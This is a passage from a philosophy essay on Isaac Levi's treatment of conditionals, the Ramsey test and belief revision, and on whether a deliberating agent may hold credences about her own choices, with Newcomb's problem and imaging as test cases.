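To accept the nested conditional, a reader of the polls supposes that a Republican wins and keeps that supposition while also supposing that Reagan loses, which leaves Anderson. When she considers the simple conditional, she doesn't have to keep her belief that a Republican will win. She held it only because she expected Reagan to win, so she gives it up and expects Carter to win. Chandler's diagnosis is similar. Given McGee's principle and some standard rules of revision, modus ponens fails in such cases when two conditions hold. Supposing the inner if-clause ("Reagan doesn't win") must make the agent give up the outer one ("a Republican wins"), and it must also be true that she would not accept the inner conditional if she came to disbelieve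 the outer if-clause.

If conditionals have truth values, the example casts doubt on a basic rule for inferring truths from truths. Levi thinks it shows only that an agent may accept a judgement under two suppositions but not under just one of them. However, this explanation requires the reading on which she keeps h. On the other reading, using Levi's 1988 rules, supposing a Republican victory changes nothing, because she already expects one. If she then supposed that Reagan loses, she would expect Carter to win, so she would reject the nested conditional itself. Levi said that he did not know which reading best fits English.

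The hardest case is a conditional whose if-clause is itself a conditional. Gärdenfors took an example from Bas van Fraassen: if a vase breaks when someone drops it, it also breaks when someone throws it at a wall. Levi replies that "this vase breaks if dropped on the floor" ascribes a disposition to the vase, and so can belong to a corpus, like the sister's belief about the cake. The whole sentence is then an ordinary conditional connecting two such ascriptions, and the plain test applies.

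Levi also suggested how to treat the sentence as a genuine nested conditional. The agent must change K so that "if someone drops the vase, it will break" becomes acceptable, and she can do this by supposing that the vase is disposed to break when dropped. This works well for vases, but people who think that talk of dispositions is meaningless can't use it. It also leaves some cases undecided, such as "if Anna will come if Ben does, we need more chairs". The agent could make the if-clause acceptable by supposing that Anna has promised to keep Ben company, or that Ben will bring both their families in his car. The number of chairs needed may depend on which she supposes, and Levi gives no general rule for choosing.

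He admitted that he had no single condition covering both simple and nested conditionals, writing, "To this charge I cheerfully plead guilty". Lindström, in *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, counts this gap against him. Arló-Costa later filled part of this gap with a formal system in which agents can revise their beliefs by conditionals as well as by ordinary sentences. One of its axioms is that when c is itself a conditional, denying "if a, then c" amounts to accepting "if a, then not c". But the system takes the result of revising by a conditional as given, so it provides a logic for nested conditionals but doesn't determine what to suppose about Anna and Ben.

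### Rival ways out

Other philosophers have tried to keep conditionals in the corpus. Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz explored weakening either Preservation or the test. Chandler objects that their weaker test puts very strict conditions on beliefs about conditionals. Richard Bradley proposes that Preservation protect a conditional only if its if-clause is consistent with the new information. Learning that Anna took the cake rules out "Ben or Dora", so the sister could drop "if it was Ben or Dora, it was Ben". But Chandler shows that extending this rule to nested conditionals makes it inconsistent with the Ramsey test and ordinary AGM rules.

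Hans Rott, Sven Ove Hansson and others reject the assumption that expanding a corpus always produces another acceptable corpus, because once a corpus contains conditionals, adding a fact may require giving some of them up. They are right, and the proof needs the assumption. But if the sister believed the conditional was true, they still have to explain what she has learned that counts against it.

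Lindström answers that a conditional expresses different propositions depending on the speaker's beliefs. For example, someone may think the old oak will still be standing if there is a storm tomorrow. When she learns that termites have infested it, she stops accepting the sentence, but she need not reject the proposition it expressed before. Lindström can therefore keep the Ramsey test, Preservation and truth values, and his test also applies to nested conditionals.

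But in the model that Lindström uses to prove his view consistent, a simple conditional has the same truth value in every world that the agent considers possible. She can therefore never be in doubt about it, or settle it by finding out which of those worlds is actual. So these truth values make little difference to inquiry, and for that purpose his account is very close to Levi's, though it treats nested conditionals more uniformly.

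Neil Tennant denies that the theorem shows any conflict. In *Belief-Revision, the Ramsey Test, Monotonicity, and the So-Called Impossibility Results* (2008), he argues that Gärdenfors's proof treats expansions as if they were revisions. If Monotonicity covers only genuine revisions, the proof fails, and Tennant establishes a consistency result instead. The sister does only expand her corpus when she has learned "a or b" and then supposes "b or d", whereas if she has learned a, the same supposition requires her to revise it. But the Ramsey test is supposed to cover both cases, and that is how it leads from one to the other. Tennant's point also does not affect Levi's argument from possibility, which involves only an expansion and does not use Monotonicity.

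Leitgeb's *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* (2010) gives Levi's option its clearest formal support. He builds models for conditionals that describe nothing and have only the role in inference that the Ramsey test gives them, and he works out which assumptions fail in three versions of Gärdenfors's theorem. Both the test and Preservation follow from his postulates, so there is no need to choose between them. This shows that Levi's position is coherent, but not that ordinary conditionals are of this kind.

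*McGee's Counterexample to the Ramsey Test* (Cantwell, Lindström and Rabinowicz 2017) discusses a separate objection to the test, which does not depend on whether conditionals belong in the corpus. An agent hears from a seemingly trustworthy source that p, and also that if not p, then q. She appears entitled to accept the conditional. But if she learned that p was false, she would know that the source was wrong about p, and would have reason to doubt the conditional too.

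Levi could reply that someone who merely supposes not-p may keep "p or q" for the sake of the argument, if it has enough informational value. But they would then be keeping a claim that someone who learned not-p ought to doubt, and in 1988 Levi had modelled supposing on legitimate changes of belief.

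## How should an agent suppose each of her own options?

Before the man in Ramsey's story declines the cake, he has to consider what will happen if he eats it and if he doesn't. While he is deciding, his corpus contains neither "I will eat it" nor "I will not eat it". Under Levi's test he therefore supposes each option simply by adding it to his corpus. If he fully believes that such cake always makes him ill, he concludes that he will be ill if he eats it. If he thinks only that it often does, he relies on a conditional credence, which is how probable he considers illness given that he eats the cake.

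The next morning he looks back on his choice and believes that he didn't eat it. Supposing that he ate it conflicts with his beliefs only at that point.

### Options as serious possibilities

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) holds that an agent who is choosing must judge each of her options to be a serious possibility, meaning that she hasn't ruled it out. She can be certain that she will take one of them, but not certain which.

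Suppose the man breaks this rule. He is sure that he never eats anything that disagrees with him, and sure that this cake disagrees with him, so he is sure that he won't eat it. To suppose that he eats it, he has to give up one of the first two beliefs. A generalisation usually has more informational value than a belief about one cake, so he keeps the generalisation and gives up the belief about the cake. When he then adds "I eat it", he infers that the cake agrees with him, which seems to be a reason to eat it. He could avoid this by keeping his beliefs about the cake, but informational value alone would not require this.

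On Levi's view, the man no longer has the option of eating the cake. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), quotes an earlier statement of this view: once an agent has settled that she won't do something, "feasibility is also precluded". Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that someone who is certain he will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white, which is true in the ordinary sense of "able". But the cake example shows why an agent who compares options by Levi's test should not start from a corpus that excludes one of them.

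Levi goes further and holds that a deliberating agent should not assign any credence to her taking a particular option. His slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. This applies only to the choice she is making now, and she may predict her later choices as she would someone else's.

Ramsey had said something similar in the manuscript that contains the cake example. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, draw attention to his remark that a person can have a degree of belief in q given p "without a definite degree of belief in p", when p is something she can make true or false. Textbooks usually define credence in q given p as the ratio P(p and q)/P(p), which requires a credence in p. Levi therefore needs conditional credences that don't depend on this definition. Many philosophers accept such credences for other reasons, among them Hájek, who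 rejects Levi's thesis.

### Betting on one's own choice

Levi's main argument concerns bets. Suppose the man values declining the cake at 10 and eating it at 6. Someone then offers to sell him, for a price c, a bet that pays 5 if he declines the cake. He now has four options.

| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the cake | 15 − c | 10 |
| Eats the cake | 6 − c | 6 |

At any price up to 5, taking the bet and declining is at least as good as every other option, so he should be willing to pay the full 5 that he stands to win. If the price he will pay measures his credence, he is certain that he will decline. Eating is then not a serious possibility, so it is not one of his options. The same reasoning applies whenever one option is better than another, so only the best options would ever be available, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.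 Levi avoids this result by denying that the man has a credence about what he will choose.

Rabinowicz replies that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Likewise, if the man doubts that he will decline the cake, he should not pay 5 for a chance to win 5.

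Levi answers that the man controls both the bet and the act, so he can be sure of doing both if he chooses both. If he considers the bet on its own, he is no longer deliberating about the cake and can predict what he will do. This answers the motorist example, but Rabinowicz also has a more general objection. When the offer of a bet gives someone a motive to act, the price he will pay is no longer a good measure of what he believes. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he had a bet that paid him a million dollars for it.

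Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would avoid the extra motive. The man agrees to buy or sell the bet at a stated price, whichever the other party demands, and has no idea which it will be. Under one rule for choosing under uncertainty, he will agree only if the price matches his credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, and that under Levi's own rule for such choices the man would refuse.

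In 2007 Levi conceded that credences about one's own options need not be incoherent, but he objected that an agent cannot use them to work out the value of those options, which makes them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Rabinowicz suggests that they can still save effort, because someone who is unlikely to choose an unattractive option need not spend much time on it. He also asks why an agent should discard a well-founded prediction when she starts to deliberate, since starting to deliberate gives her no new evidence.

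These are good reasons not to forbid self-prediction altogether. But Levi's account of supposing needs only the weaker claim that the agent can compare her options without using such predictions. She can do this if she has credences about the consequences of each option, given that she takes it.

### Imaging

An agent can also evaluate an act without using conditional credences. In *Tenable conditionals*, Williams (2010) distinguishes supposing something as actual from supposing it as counterfactual. If we suppose as actual that Oswald did not kill Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, because we know that Kennedy was killed. If we suppose it as counterfactual, we may conclude that nobody would have killed him.

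The usual method for the first kind of supposition is conditioning. An agent who conditions on A discards the possible worlds where A is false and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

David Lewis described imaging, one candidate for the second kind, in 1976. For each world w, let w(A) be the world most similar to w where A is true. If A is already true at w, then w(A) is w itself. Imaging moves the whole probability of w to w(A). The probability of B after imaging on A is therefore:

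P_A(B) = the sum of P(w) over all worlds w such that B is true at w(A)

This sum is also the probability of "if A, then B" on Stalnaker's account, because he counts that conditional as true at w exactly when B is true at w(A). As Williams explains, imaging gives philosophers who believe that conditionals have truth values their own version of the Ramsey test. James Joyce, who defended causal decision theory in a 1999 book, preferred to require only that the probability of B under the supposition be at least as high as the probability of the conditional, which allows for cases where no single world is the most similar.

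Collins recommended imaging for supposition and AGM revision for changes of belief. The two methods suit different questions. If the man's sister finds out that he took the cake, she learns something about how hungry he was. When she asks instead what would happen if he took it, she may want to leave her opinion of his hunger unchanged. Imaging allows this, provided that his hunger is the same in the most similar world where he takes the cake.

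Levi was convinced that imaging was "ill suited to capture suppositional reasoning", above all in practical deliberation. His account of the corpus gives a reason, which is easiest to see in a puzzle that has divided decision theorists for decades.

### Newcomb's problem

The sister can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Her credence that the prediction was right is 0.9 whichever she does.

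If she conditions on each option, the closed box alone is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Taking both is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000, or $101,000. So she should take only the closed box.

Causal decision theorists object that her choice cannot affect what is already in the closed box. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states their rule as:

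U(A) = Σ P(K)·u(A, K)

Each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does, and u(A, K) is the value of doing A if K is true. Here she needs only two, that the closed box is full and that it is empty. Let q be her credence that it is full. Taking only the closed box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. Imaging gives the same result if the closed box has the same contents in the most similar world where she chooses differently.

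The value of q depends on what she expects to do. Let p be her credence that she will take only the closed box. The box is full if she does so and the prediction was right, or if she takes both and the prediction was wrong:

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

For example, if q is 0.3, p must be 0.25, and if q is 0.5, p must be 0.5. So if she has a definite credence that the box is full, she also has a definite credence about her own choice, which Levi forbids. Rabinowicz gives the general formula, which applies to any event that is more likely given one option than another.

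Hájek uses this kind of dependence against Levi. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq, Levi's thesis forbids him a credence about whether she will be worried. In Newcomb's problem, the thesis forbids the sister a credence about the contents of a box that someone filled before she began to deliberate. Levi can accept these consequences, but they make his thesis considerably less plausible.

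Hájek also argues that causal decision theory needs credences about options in such cases, because without them the agent has no credence in the hypotheses K. She does need them to calculate a value for each option, but not to compare the two options in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. So the formula for q does not by itself refute the argument for taking both boxes.

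She cannot always leave the credence open. In "Death in Damascus", an example Rabinowicz discusses, a man must stay where he is or flee to another town. Death, a good predictor, is waiting in whichever town it expects him to choose. Neither option is better regardless of where Death is, so the man needs a credence about Death's location, which depends on what he expects to do. The more inclined he is to flee, the safer it looks to stay, and vice versa. Rabinowicz thinks self-prediction explains this instability. A follower of Levi could reply that the example shows why an agent shouldn't base her choice on such predictions.

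Now suppose the sister is certain that the prediction is right, so she fully believes that the closed box is full if and only if she takes it alone. Both options are still serious possibilities for her. If she supposes that she takes both boxes by expanding her corpus, she keeps this belief and infers that the closed box is empty. If she uses imaging, some probability moves from worlds where she takes only a full box to worlds where she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, an outcome her corpus rules out. Imaging therefore violates Preservation, because the supposition is compatible with everything she believes and should not have made her give up any of it.

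Anyone who, like Levi, uses the corpus as a standard of serious possibility has good reason to object to this. A causal decision theorist would answer that the agent can infer from her belief about the predictor what she will find in the box, but not what she would cause by taking both boxes.

### What Levi says about the problem

In the 2007 essay, Levi argues that if deliberation crowds out prediction, such predicaments "are not proper decision problems" and so are not cases in which causal decision theory conflicts with its rivals. These figures should therefore not be read as his recommendation to take only the closed box. He had discussed the puzzle as early as 1975, in *Newcomb's many problems*.

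Levi's 2007 argument depends on taking the predictor's reliability to mean that an agent probably takes one box if the predictor expects her to, and probably takes two if the predictor expects that. But to evaluate an option, she needs the probability of each prediction given her choice. To work that out, she also needs an unconditional credence in each prediction. Together with the predictor's reliability, that credence fixes a credence about her own choice.

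This can affect what she should do. Suppose she thinks that 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to take one box do so, that 90% of those it expects to take both do so, and that it expects only one person in 10,000 to take one box. Her credence that the closed box is full, given that she takes only that box, is then just under 0.0009, because the predictor is wrong about nearly everyone who takes one box. If she conditions on each option, she now values the closed box alone at about $899 and both boxes at about $1,011, so she should take both.

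Levi's objection doesn't cover every version of the problem. In the version above, the agent's credence that the prediction is right is 0.9 given either choice. This provides the conditional credences directly and leaves p open. The figures fix p, at 0.5, only if the predictor is also 90% reliable in Levi's sense. Levi needs a further reason to deny that the agent faces a proper decision in the version that leaves p open.

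Levi accepts theories of choice that evaluate an option by the conditional probabilities of its consequences, without assigning a probability to the option itself. He rejects Richard Jeffrey's theory, which conditions on acts but also assigns them unconditional probabilities, and he rejects causal decision theory where it conflicts with Jeffrey's. He accepts the approach of the statistician Leonard Savage as a special case, in which the relevant states of the world are probabilistically independent of the agent's acts. In the essay, he does not recommend either choice in Newcomb's problem.

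*Two-boxing is irrational* defends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem on grounds close to Levi's treatment of supposition. Someone who is still undecided can reasonably think that if he were to take one box, he would almost certainly get a million. He can say "were" without believing that he won't take just one box.

The sister may judge differently after she chooses. Suppose she takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. If she follows the tense rule that Levi took from Dudman and keeps her beliefs about what happened before her choice, she must say that she would have got nothing by taking only the closed box. Defenders of taking both boxes often appeal to this thought. Levi's test allows her to accept it afterwards, but this doesn't imply that she should have supposed her options in the same way before choosing, when she did not know what the box contained.

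### Joyce on predicting one's own acts

Joyce answered Levi in a 2002 paper that Liu and Price quote. He agrees that it is absurd to take an option because one is likely to take it. But he sees no need to ban credences about which option one will take, so long as those credences play no part in calculating the value of any option.

In Newcomb's problem, p does affect the options' values through q. If p rises from 0.25 to 0.75, q rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and each option becomes worth $400,000 more. The difference between them is still $1,000, so the same option remains better. In "Death in Damascus", however, a change in what the man expects to do can change which option is better. Joyce's condition is therefore hard to meet in such cases unless the agent's credences about the hypotheses K stay fixed while her credences about her choice change.

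Joyce holds that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. As an option comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and she has made her decision when she is certain. Joyce thinks her growing confidence is itself evidence of what she will decide, so it is not wishful thinking. He concedes that these credences don't justify a choice and calls them "a kind of epiphenomena", but he thinks we need them to explain how deliberation causes action.

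Liu and Price think the dispute is largely about terminology. Joyce speaks of a belief about one's decision where Ramsey would have spoken of an intention. Joyce also accepts that a deliberating agent may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do, which is much of what Levi's supporters want.

A case from *Prediction and Decision* (2026) supports distinguishing the two states. A volunteer lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls his thoughts and behaviour, and they tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He predicts he will go, but he has not decided to. If he decided to go, he would also have a view of his future, but it would rest on his reasons for walking rather than on evidence that he will. The state Joyce describes responds to how good the options look, so it resembles a decision more than it resembles the volunteer's prediction.

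Liu and Price's diagnosis therefore removes much of the disagreement about self-prediction, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should evaluate an act by conditioning or by imaging. Even if Levi and Joyce agreed on what to call a belief and what to call an intention, the sister would still need to know whether to change her opinion about what is in the closed box when she supposes that she takes both.
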